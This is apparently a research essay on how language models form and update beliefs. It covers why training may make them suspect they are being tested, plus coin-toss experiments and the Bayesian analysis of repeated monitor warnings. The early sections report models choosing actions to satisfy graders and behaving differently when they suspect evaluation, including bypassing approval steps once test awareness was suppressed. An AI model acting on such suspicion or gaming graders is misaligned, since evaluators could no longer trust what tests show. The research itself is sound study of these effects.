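Suppose that 98 of every 100 long tool-using episodes in training are artificial, and that one in ten of the artificial episodes looks exactly like real work. Among the episodes that look real, 9.8 are artificial and 2 are real. An ideal predictor trained on this mixture would estimate an 83% chance that an episode that looks real is artificial. It would keep that estimate after release, when nearly all of its work was real. Making the training tasks more realistic would raise this estimate, because more of the artificial episodes would look real.

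Training does not directly reward a model for believing that it is being graded, but a model that anticipates its grader can earn more reward than one that doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, describes some signs of this. Anthropic examined coding tasks from training with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. In some kinds of task, the descriptions often mentioned a grader when the model's own text did not. Usually the model seemed only to register that a grader existed. Sometimes it seemed to be choosing its actions to satisfy the grader, almost exclusively in the tasks that Anthropic had classed as most open to exploitation.

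This grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings, which is consistent with a learned expectation that depends partly on context. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent content and that the model version studied was not the one released.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report of a similar trend in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose open statements of suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training.

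Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. If one test and one real transcript are picked at random, a model's scores rated the test as more likely to be a test between 76% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6). Guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

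These figures measure discrimination, which a prior doesn't affect, because a model that became more suspicious of every transcript by the same amount would still rank them in the same order. The prior does affect how often models label transcripts of real work as tests. In a separate comparison, six models judged real coding sessions that the same six models had generated. They answered "test" about half the time, with averages of 41% for sessions generated by Claude Opus 4.5, 53% for GPT sessions and 60% for Gemini sessions.

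This does not show a prior of 50%, because the questions mention tests, which may itself raise suspicion, and the answers depended heavily on wording. On two benchmarks made of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction (0 to 5%), but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, since a good benchmark task comes from an evaluator and resembles something a person would want done. But a model that answers this way has no single probability for "this is a test", just as Smolin and Wilder's weaker models had no single decision threshold.

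Other measurements look for suspicion that nobody asked about. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29% of transcripts in the main behavioural test suite, judging by the model's internal activity. It also breaks the results down by turn:

| What Anthropic found in the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test | 83.0% |
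| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Statement in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model mentioned a test in its text in 1.1% of turns, while either the text or the internal measure showed clear signs of suspicion in 7.6%, so reading the text alone would have missed most of these turns. The internal measure also did not flag most of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test, so neither is a complete record of what the model suspected.

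Anthropic used three main methods for Mythos 5: applying the natural language autoencoder, checking for patterns of internal activity associated with being tested or observed, and asking the model at the end of each transcript how likely the transcript was to be synthetic. All three gave high readings on Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, but they agreed only weakly with one another, so the system card gives no single rate. Scenarios Anthropic built from real coding sessions produced the lowest readings. These were comparable to those for genuine sessions on the internal-activity measure but markedly higher on the other two.

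All of these transcripts were tests, so a high reading may mean only that the model was right. The readings also rose with how suspicious a scenario was, as ordinary updating on evidence would predict. In one of the most suspicious scenarios, the model found a note from an earlier copy of itself about undermining the security of its own sandbox. A learned prior that is too high would show up as suspicion during genuine high-stakes work, but Anthropic says it lacks a reliable source of comparable transcripts from such work. The clearest evidence for such a prior is therefore still the models' answers about real coding sessions, with the weaknesses described above.

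### What suspicion does to behaviour

An agent's belief that it is being tested can affect its decisions in two opposite ways. It may ignore a warning because nobody can be hurt in a fake system, or act on the warning because ignoring it may be the mistake the test is designed to catch. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Mythos 5 found an unresolved dose warning on a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner. The dose was ten times the normal one, and a machine was due to dispense it with no pharmacist on duty. The model doubted that there was a patient but still took the warning seriously. In its reasoning, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and concluded that it should escalate the problem without intervening itself.

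The evidence is mixed on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A model's statement that it is being tested is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave.

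To change Mythos 5's suspicion that it was being tested, Anthropic suppressed three patterns in the model's internal activity. It had derived one of them from descriptions of agents behaving differently when unobserved. Suppressing that pattern made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. The largest increases were in bypassing approval steps and accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Suppressing the other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects. Suppressing some unrelated patterns, as controls, raised misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the network.

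If the effect is real, a model's suspicion that it is being tested is connected to how much it trusts its sources, because a model that was less suspicious of a test also believed strangers more readily. Anthropic had considered one reason for this in a passage on Claude Opus 4.6 that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Wondering whether it is in a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Its suspicion of a test would then partly be a suspicion that something in the conversation is not what it appears to be.

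### How a wrong date can suggest a test

When a model is wrong about the current year, real material often looks fake to it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives an example from a writer who used Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In its chain of thought, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen without any error in the updating. Suppose a model starts with a 20% probability that it is in a test. It assumes the year is 2024, so it assigns a 2025 date a probability of only 5% in real use, but 50% in a test, because test writers can choose any date. A 2025 date then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a test, which raises the probability of a test from 20% to 71%. If a second model correctly assumed the year was 2025 and assigned the date a 90% probability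 in real use, the same evidence would lower its probability of a test from 20% to 12%.

The date could then determine whether an agent acts on a warning. Suppose a warning raises the probability of corrupted records to 30%, and the agent stops when the chance of real damage exceeds 10%, counting damage inside a test as harmless. For the second model, the chance of real damage is 0.3 × 0.88, or about 26%, so it stops. For the first, it is 0.3 × 0.29, or about 9%, so it continues. Both models assign the same probability to corruption, but the first assigns a lower probability to the records being real.

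More documents with 2025 dates would hardly change the first model's estimate, since both a careful test and a real office would have consistent dates. A live web search might change it more. If the model estimates that only one test in 20 could produce convincing search results from 2025, such results have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of reality, and the chance of a test drops from 71% to 11%. This may be why a search succeeded with Gemini 3 where Karpathy's proofs had failed. The estimate would stay at 71% if the model expected every test to include a convincing copy of the internet.

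## How far accumulating evidence moves a language model

A wrong prior, such as an outdated belief about the year, causes lasting trouble only if the model is slow to revise it as evidence accumulates. Researchers have mostly studied this with coin tosses, because they can compute the exact Bayesian prediction after every toss and compare it with the model's.

### Coin tosses

Gupta and colleagues measured the prior by giving small open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and comparing the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's rate of heads, models that had only been pretrained still put the chance of heads at about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated rate. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

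Examples worked better than statements. Three observed tosses improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the coin. To follow the updating toss by toss, the researchers used a sequence of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. They compared the models with an observer that keeps running counts of heads (α) and tails (β) but multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new toss:

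after heads: α ← γα + 1, β ← γβ

after tails: α ← γα, β ← γβ + 1

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The lower γ is, the faster old tosses lose their influence. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Instruction tuning lowered γ in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.88 to 0.47) but raised it in Mistral.

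These values imply a limit on the weight of a belief, because α + β settles at 1/(1 − γ) however long the sequence is. The limit is about 11 tosses for the Mistral model and 1.4 for the Gemma model. The original prior and the evidence from earlier tosses lose weight at the same rate. At γ = 0.88, ten more tosses reduce either to 28% of its previous weight, so an initial bias towards heads soon fades, along with most of the evidence that replaced it.

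Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors, not faulty updating. Giving older tosses less weight (a γ below 1) is reasonable if the coin's bias may change. The bias did change in this experiment, and a prompt that only lists tosses doesn't rule out a change. If the bias is fixed, discounting older tosses discards useful evidence.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins whose probability of heads stayed fixed at 25, 50 or 75%. They showed the models 100 tosses, one per conversational turn, and compared their predictions with those of a Bayesian observer with a Beta(1,1) prior. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%,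 while the larger ones often went nearly to 0 or 100% when the Bayesian prediction was still moderate. Samanta and colleagues therefore think the close match that Gupta and colleagues found depends heavily on circumstances.

The researchers describe the larger models as overconfident, but the prompt may explain part of the overshoot. It told the models to predict the next flip and to answer with only A or B. The researchers then took the probability of the letter that stood for heads as the model's belief. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, predicting heads every time gives the most correct answers. A model following this rule would put nearly all its probability on one letter even if it had estimated the coin's bias perfectly, which could look like excessive updating.

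### The direction of an update and its size

Models do better on tests of the direction of their updates than on tests of the size. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured both in pretrained models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. They compared each model's updates with Bayesian updates calculated from its own probabilities, so they were testing consistency, not accuracy.

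In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker mentions a preference for reading "social observers". The observed update is how much this remark changes the model's log-odds between the two authors. The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the model finds the remark from an admirer of each author. In a consistent model, the two updates are equal.

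The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Across 6,460 combinations of categories (such as authors), evidence and preceding conversation, it rose steadily with model size, ranging from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. However, the slope of observed against expected updates was only 0.295 to 0.482, when it should have been 1, and 24 to 36% of the updates went in the wrong direction, depending on the model.

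If the copying agent's updates fell short by the same factor, it would reach even odds somewhere between the 14th and the 22nd warning instead of at the seventh. But the experiment may exaggerate the shortfall, because random noise in the expected updates lowers the slope as well as the correlation. Dividing each slope by its correlation removes much of this effect, but the observed updates were still only 50 to 74% as large as expected. Imran and colleagues also found that the shortfall grew as the evidence sentences became less probable, and those sentences were much less probable than the names they pointed to. They do not settle on a cause for the shortfall.

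A correlation doesn't measure the size of updates. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. The steady improvement with model size is therefore compatible with both the overshooting in *BayesBench* and Gupta and colleagues' finding that model size made no clear difference to how much models in one family learned from example tosses.

Correct inference about a hidden cause also doesn't guarantee correct predictions from it. In another *BayesBench* task, the model saw 50 ratings from an unknown user, had to work out which of four types the user belonged to, and then predicted the user's rating of another item. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance from the exact Bayesian probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. For the user's type, the distance fell from 61 in the smallest Llama model to 45 in the largest. For the predicted rating,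 it rose from 28 to 53. (Some distance was unavoidable, since the reference used full rating distributions and the models saw only averages.)

Errors in updating accumulate when a model also decides what evidence to collect. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models without reasoning in a game of 20 Questions and in an environment called ProteinWorld. After only a few experiments, the models' probabilities were far from the exact Bayesian ones. When the models relied on their own updating, their final success rates were at least 30% lower than with exact updates.

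Yet exact updating isn't always the best policy for a model whose assumptions are wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a study published by Apple, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some came close to Bayes' rule, while others used a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristics often did better on the task itself, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

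Suppose, for example, that the copying agent treats seven copies of one stored reading as seven independent warnings. If it updates exactly on each one, it reaches a 69% probability of corruption, although the correct figure is 0.3%. A second agent that makes the same mistake but moves only 35% as far after each warning reaches 1.5%. The second agent would do worse on a test of consistency, although its answer is much closer to the correct figure.

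### How to measure the weight of a belief

None of these measures gives the number of observations that a model's existing belief is worth. Li and colleagues measured this in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They told each model that a coin had an unknown but fixed probability of heads, gave it some old evidence, and then added new tosses, usually 16. They varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence, π, and in the new tosses, κ, and fitted the model's final prediction with a linear regression:

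p = c + aπ + Sκ

The coefficient a is the influence that the old evidence still has, and S is the influence of the new tosses. If there are m new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

w = m × a/S

For a Bayesian observer who has seen n old tosses and m new ones, and whose original prior was worth w₀ tosses, a is n/(w₀ + n + m) and S is m/(w₀ + n + m). The denominators cancel, so the weight w is n. With 64 old tosses, 16 new ones and a uniform prior (w₀ = 2), a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. A model with a = 0.50 and S = 0.38 would have a weight of 21. If a model squeezes all its predictions towards 50%, a and S shrink by the same factor and the weight doesn't change.

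When there is no old evidence, the method measures the weight of the prior itself. Asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B behaved as if its prior were worth 887 tosses, compared with about 20 for Qwen3-8B and about 7 for Qwen3.8-27B. But how strongly Llama appeared to hold its prior depended on how the question was asked. When Li and colleagues instead read the probability it gave to heads as the next item in the sequence, its prior was worth only 14 tosses.

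### Records and summaries

Li and colleagues presented the same coin tosses either as a record of every outcome in order or as a summary of only the totals, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. If the coin's bias is fixed, the order carries no information about it, so a Bayesian observer would draw the same conclusion from both.

The same new tosses moved most of the models' estimates by different amounts, depending on whether the earlier tosses were given as a record or a summary. The researchers took records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.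 Only Qwen3-32B's estimates moved by the same amount in both cases, but not when the question changed.

A Bayesian observer would give 64 tosses the weight of 64 observations in every case. The nine models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were presented as a record, and 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The table shows the weights for five of the models, under a question about the next 100 tosses and a question about the next toss.

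| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 on average. The three largest gave records and summaries similar weight when asked about the next toss, but that weight was equivalent to only 21 to 32 observations.

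The smallest models seem to use the proportion in a summary and largely ignore the number of tosses. When the stated number rose from 8 to 64, the weight they gave the summary should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5 on the question about the next 100 tosses. The weight grew fivefold in Qwen3-32B and fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B, ending well above 64 in both. Sixteen new tosses usually moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave their totals as when it listed each toss.

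Before testing the larger local models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. They predicted that the question and the form of the evidence would affect the weight, and this held in five of six cases. Their predictions about how the form would affect it held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate. It is therefore fairly safe to expect a summary to behave differently from its record, but not to predict which will be harder to change.

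### Why the weight goes missing

Li and colleagues propose that the models reread the earlier text each time they answer, and that the weight of their belief comes from that reading rather than from a running count of the evidence. In one test, the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B process a record of 64 tosses, then blocked later text from attending to the first 48 outcomes. The record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its original value, and its weight fell to 29%. If the model had already stored a count, hiding those outcomes should have reduced both much less.

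Adding a steering vector (a chosen pattern of numbers) to the network's internal activity also changed the prediction, without any evidence being supplied. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, this produced about the same prediction as a real record. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. Unlike those two models, Qwen3.8-27B carries information forward in a recurrent state in most of its layers. Its steered prediction lasted through new tosses at least as well as the effect of a real record did, so the account may not fit every type of network.

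Another test is to let a model reason before it answers, so that it can write down the totals and reread them. Li and colleagues did this with three models, then asked about the next toss. When the models answered directly, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 if the tosses were presented as a record and 16 to 107 if they were presented as a summary. With reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms. In 94 to 99% of the reasoning texts, the model added the old and new totals and calculated a single proportion.

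The models relied on the totals they had written, even when these were wrong. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, it followed its own count in 179 of 183 cases. Only 64 to 79% of answers based on a 64-toss record matched the true totals, compared with 94 to 99% of those based on a summary. Because of the counting, a record also took more than twice as many tokens as its summary.

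Three proprietary models did better. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66, with little difference between a record and a summary for either model. GPT-6 Sol gave them 67 to 72 when it saw a record but only 39 to 49 when it saw a summary. Claude's reasoning could not be switched off, and the other two models' replies don't show what computation came before them, so these results are no evidence against the account. But they suggest that the extreme values in the open models are not typical of the newest systems.

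### Too little updating or too much

In some of these experiments, models barely responded to new evidence, while in others they responded too strongly. Li and colleagues produced both results by moving a line break. After a record of 64 tosses, they added 16 new ones, either on a separate line or at the end of the same line, and measured the effect on the predicted next outcome as a slope. A Bayesian observer's slope would be 0.20 in both cases.

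| Model | New tosses on a separate line | New tosses on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |

When the recent evidence appeared on a separate line, the models gave it too much weight, although the prompt specified that the coin's bias was fixed. When it appeared on the same line, two of the models nearly ignored it. Samanta and colleagues found a related effect in Qwen 2.5 3B, whose average error was 26 percentage points with one toss per message, 15 with ten per message and 18 with all 100 together.

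Measuring a model's belief in different ways can produce the same disagreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted next outcome followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, while the model's estimate for the next 100 tosses followed it with a slope of only 0.02. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the slopes were 0.01 for the next outcome and 0.99 for the estimate. The gap was smaller in the larger models, whose estimates also followed the record. The difference between the two measures helps explain why statements had so little effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, which measured only the predicted next outcome. Similarly, models repeated a year they had been given while their verb tenses continued to imply another.

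In long conversations, the model's own replies also become part of what it reads. Samanta and colleagues gave models 100 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models read the facts in stages in one condition and discussed them with a simulated version of the poster in the other. They gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault during the discussions than when they read the facts in stages, especially early on. This bias shrank in the larger models as more evidence arrived, but tended to persist in the smaller ones.

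A similar test used patients who described their symptoms accurately. Discussing the symptoms lowered the final probability of the correct urgency level in five of the seven models, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The models' own replies may have influenced their later judgements, but the simulated users also rephrased the evidence, and the experiment did not separate these two effects.

Drift of this kind can occur without decisive new evidence. Samanta and colleagues cite *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), in which Geng and colleagues found that models' stances drift as context accumulates. That study had no Bayesian benchmark for how far stances should move, so some of the drift could have been a reasonable response to what the models had read rather than excessive updating. The martingale test avoids this problem by checking whether predictions drift on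 average when no new information arrives. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models failed this test on simple synthetic data.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' beliefs with a Bayesian reference in games with hidden information. In the early rounds, beliefs inferred from the models' internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. The updating got worse as the games went on, so a test of only a few turns would miss the decline.

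The results show that an experimenter can make the same language model look stubborn or easily swayed by changing the layout, the question or the length of the interaction. They don't support a general claim that language models are one or the other. A prior inferred from a single setup may partly reflect that setup.

### A warning that survives only in a summary

On long tasks, an agent's transcript often grows longer than the model can read at once, so the agent's software may replace the earlier part with a summary. If that part contained warnings, the agent's later decisions depend on how much weight it gives the summary.

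Suppose an agent has seen 64 warnings from a monitor, 48 of them genuine, and its summary records both numbers. Of the next 16 warnings, only four are genuine. Pooling all 80 warnings gives an estimate that 65% are genuine. If the agent treated the summary as worth 9 observations, the lowest weight that Li and colleagues measured in their nine open models, its estimate would be 43%. If it treated the summary as worth 151, the highest, its estimate would be 70%. An agent that acts only on warnings it considers more likely than not to be genuine would ignore the next one at 43% and act on it at 70%.

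Many summaries would omit the numbers and say only that the warnings had usually been genuine, or usually false. The closest equivalent in the coin experiments is a rate reported by a source. The three proprietary models weighted such a report as only 0.7 to 2.1 observations, so a few new tosses could outweigh it. The open models were much less consistent. When asked about the next 100 tosses, five of the six local models weighted the report as 11 to 288 observations, and the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not revise the reported rate at all.

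A summary can also turn a finding into an instruction. For example, a transcript might show that 20 warnings were false, while its summary says "ignore the monitor's warnings". In Li and colleagues' coin experiments, none of the models revised an instruction about the coin's bias when the question concerned the next 100 tosses, and the proprietary models did not revise it under either question. An agent that treats its own summary the same way would appear to consider the monitor very unreliable, although it may only be following a badly worded note. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments did not test external memory.

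They recommend that a summary preserve the weight of a belief as well as its content. No fixed correction would work, because the errors go in both directions. Including the counts helps only if the model uses them, and the reasoning experiments suggest it often will when it has room to work through them. But the agent still can't tell from a count of 64 warnings whether they came from 64 separate checks or from one stored reading that the monitor repeated 64 times.

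## When repeated warnings add up and when they do not

An agent that can't tell whether repeated warnings come from separate checks or from one stored reading must allow for both. Even a small chance that they come from one reading can remove most of the evidence that further warnings would otherwise add.

In a version of the copying agent example with slightly simpler numbers, the prior odds of corruption are still 1 to 999, but the monitor now always warns if the copy is corrupting data, and warns after one batch in three if nothing is wrong. Seven independent warnings still raise the probability of corruption to about 69%.

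### A monitor that may be stuck

Now allow a 5% chance that the monitor is stuck on, so that it warns after every batch whatever the state of the data. If the data are intact, a run of n warnings can come about in two ways. Either the monitor is stuck, or it is working and has given n false alarms in a row, which has a probability of 0.95 × 3^−n. If the copy is corrupting data, the run is certain either way. The combined likelihood ratio of n warnings is therefore

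1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 3^−n)

The second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays at 0.05. The ratio therefore never exceeds 20, and no number of warnings can raise the probability of corruption above about 2%.

| Warnings in a row | Corruption, if warnings are independent | Corruption, if the monitor may be stuck | Chance that the monitor is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 14% |
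| 2 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 58% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.8% | 91% |
| 7 | 69% | 1.9% | 97% |
| 10 | 98% | 2.0% | 98% |

Both agents respond to the first warning in nearly the same way. After that, the second agent increasingly attributes the warnings to a stuck monitor. A more reliable monitor would raise the ceiling on the probability of corruption, to 9% if the monitor had a 1% chance of being stuck and to 50% if it had a 0.1% chance. Warnings from one monitor can make corruption more likely than not only if a stuck monitor is rarer than corruption.

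*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses hidden failures of this kind. In one example, a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

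In that last case the probability falls as the witnesses accumulate. This can happen when a working detector sometimes misses, because an unbroken run of warnings then suggests that the detector is stuck. The original version of the monitor warned on 90% of corrupted batches and 30% of intact ones. If it has the same 5% chance of being stuck, the probability of corruption peaks at about 1.2% after five warnings, then falls to 0.3% after twenty, about the same as after one. Seven warnings in a row leave it at 1.0%. Six warnings and one silence would raise it to 9.4%, because the silence rules out a stuck monitor.

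Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in the Talmud, which says that a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, unanimously found him guilty of a capital crime. They also apply it to the tests that cryptographic software repeats to check that a number is prime. After allowing for rare hidden failures, they found that some analyses had understated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2^80.

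How a monitor fails matters as well as how often. Suppose a faulty monitor warns at random, half the time, instead of sticking. It is then unlikely to produce a long unbroken run of warnings, so seven in a row still raise the probability of corruption to about 54%. Bovens and Hartmann treat unreliable instruments as random in this way in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* points out that in their model, a long series of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true. An agent that allowed only for random faults would be badly overconfident if its monitor stuck.

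A faulty monitor may still provide a little information. If it warned on all corrupted batches and 90% of intact ones, there would be no ceiling on how confident the agent could become, but the agent would need 38 warnings to consider corruption more likely than not.

### Breaking the ceiling

After seven warnings, an eighth from the same monitor raises the probability of corruption from 1.95% to 1.96%. A first warning from a second monitor, with a separate 5% chance of being stuck, would instead raise it to 5.1%. The limits on the likelihood ratio multiply, so two such monitors can raise the ratio to at most 400 and the probability to 29%, and three can raise them to 8,000 and 89%. One warning from each of seven monitors would raise the probability to 53%.

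These figures assume that the monitors fail separately. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) treats pieces of evidence as varied to the extent that they don't share reasons for being unreliable. His example is the OPERA experiment, in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The ICARUS experiment could check the result with a different detector, but both experiments used the same beam from CERN, so the check was only partly independent. If there is a 2% chance that one common fault has jammed every monitor on a server, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 50, however many monitors there are, and the probability of corruption stays below 5%.

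Two reports from one instrument can sometimes be stronger evidence than one report from each of two instruments. This can happen if faulty instruments report at random, because agreement between repeated reports is then evidence that the instrument works. Claveau found that separate sources are better if faulty ones are systematically biased, as a stuck monitor is. Claveau and Grenier note exceptions even in his model, but only where the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

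The agent can also test the monitor. Suppose that after seven warnings it runs the monitor on a batch it knows to be intact. A stuck monitor will warn, while a working one will stay silent two times in three. If the monitor is silent, it isn't stuck, so the seven warnings count fully as evidence again and the probability of corruption rises from 1.9% to 69%. If it warns, the probability falls to 0.7%. The agent should expect a warning, since it already thinks the monitor is 97% likely to be stuck and the chance of silence is only 1.8%.

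*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes a check of this sort from physics. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported seeing flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants did not see them in similar experiments. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate when no particles could have been emitted.

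### Learning the false-alarm rate

So far the agent has known that a working monitor gives false alarms one time in three. Suppose that it has to learn this rate instead, and starts with the prior Beta(1,2), which also has an average of one third but is worth only three observations. Set aside the possibility of a stuck monitor. The probability of n warnings in a row on intact data is then 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the combined likelihood ratio is

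(n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

The first warning triples the odds, as before. The second only doubles them, the third multiplies them by 1.67, and the seventh by 1.29. Together, seven warnings multiply the odds by 36, compared with 2,187 if the rate were known, and bring the probability of corruption to 3.5%. The odds can keep rising without limit, but they don't reach even until the 44th warning.

This agent discounts the later warnings, even though nobody has told it that any were false, because a run of warnings is some evidence for both a hazard and an oversensitive monitor. How quickly it discounts them depends on how strongly it holds its belief about the false-alarm rate. With a prior that has the same average but is worth 300 observations, seven warnings still raise the probability of a hazard to 66%.

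Discounting is easier to justify when the agent finds out which warnings were false. If the monitor warns on nine of ten batches that later prove intact, the agent with the light prior should put the false-alarm rate at 77%, and the next warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Some animals seem to learn this way. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* describes Western Australian magpies that heard eight recorded alarm calls. The share of time they spent vigilant fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the eighth when no snake was present, but only from 72% to 56% when there was one.

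People who work with alarms often have good reason to discount them too. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, so operators trust them less and respond more slowly and less often. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance barely changed. In the paper's second experiment, drivers ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

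Learned discounting goes wrong if the agent counts a warning as false because nothing bad has happened yet. Corrupted records may look normal until someone opens them, so the agent is assuming that the data are intact and then using that assumption as evidence against the monitor. Suppose the agent with the Beta(1,2) prior keeps working through seven warnings, sees no damage and records seven false alarms. It will give the eighth warning a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and put the probability of corruption at 0.12%. If it had left the seven warnings unresolved, it would put the probability at 4.3%.

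An agent can also go wrong by learning the wrong quantity. When corruption affects one copy in 1,000, more than 99% of first warnings are false, even from a monitor that is working properly. An agent that remembers only this percentage will apply it on a server where corruption affects one copy in ten, although the same monitor's first warning there has a 25% chance of being genuine. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* raises a similar concern about testing people without symptoms for the COVID-19 virus. People who have to isolate needlessly while infection is rare may stop responding, and may still not respond once infection is common.

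### Explanations that absorb the warnings

A stuck monitor is an example of what philosophers of science call an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that connects a theory to the observations that test it. When an observation contradicts a theory, the fault may lie in the theory or in an auxiliary. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to divide the blame. Let h be the central hypothesis, a the auxiliary, and d an observation whose only effect is to rule out their both being true. Then

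P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) P(h))

In the example, h is that the data are intact, a is that the monitor is working, and d is a run of warnings too long for a working monitor to produce on intact data. With P(h) = 0.999 and P(a | h) = 0.95, the formula gives a 98.0% probability that the data are intact, which matches the 2% ceiling on the probability of corruption. The warnings lower the agent's confidence in the data from 99.9% to 98.0% and its confidence in the monitor from 95% to 1.9%. If the agent had started with 50% confidence in the data, the same warnings would have lowered it to 4.8%.

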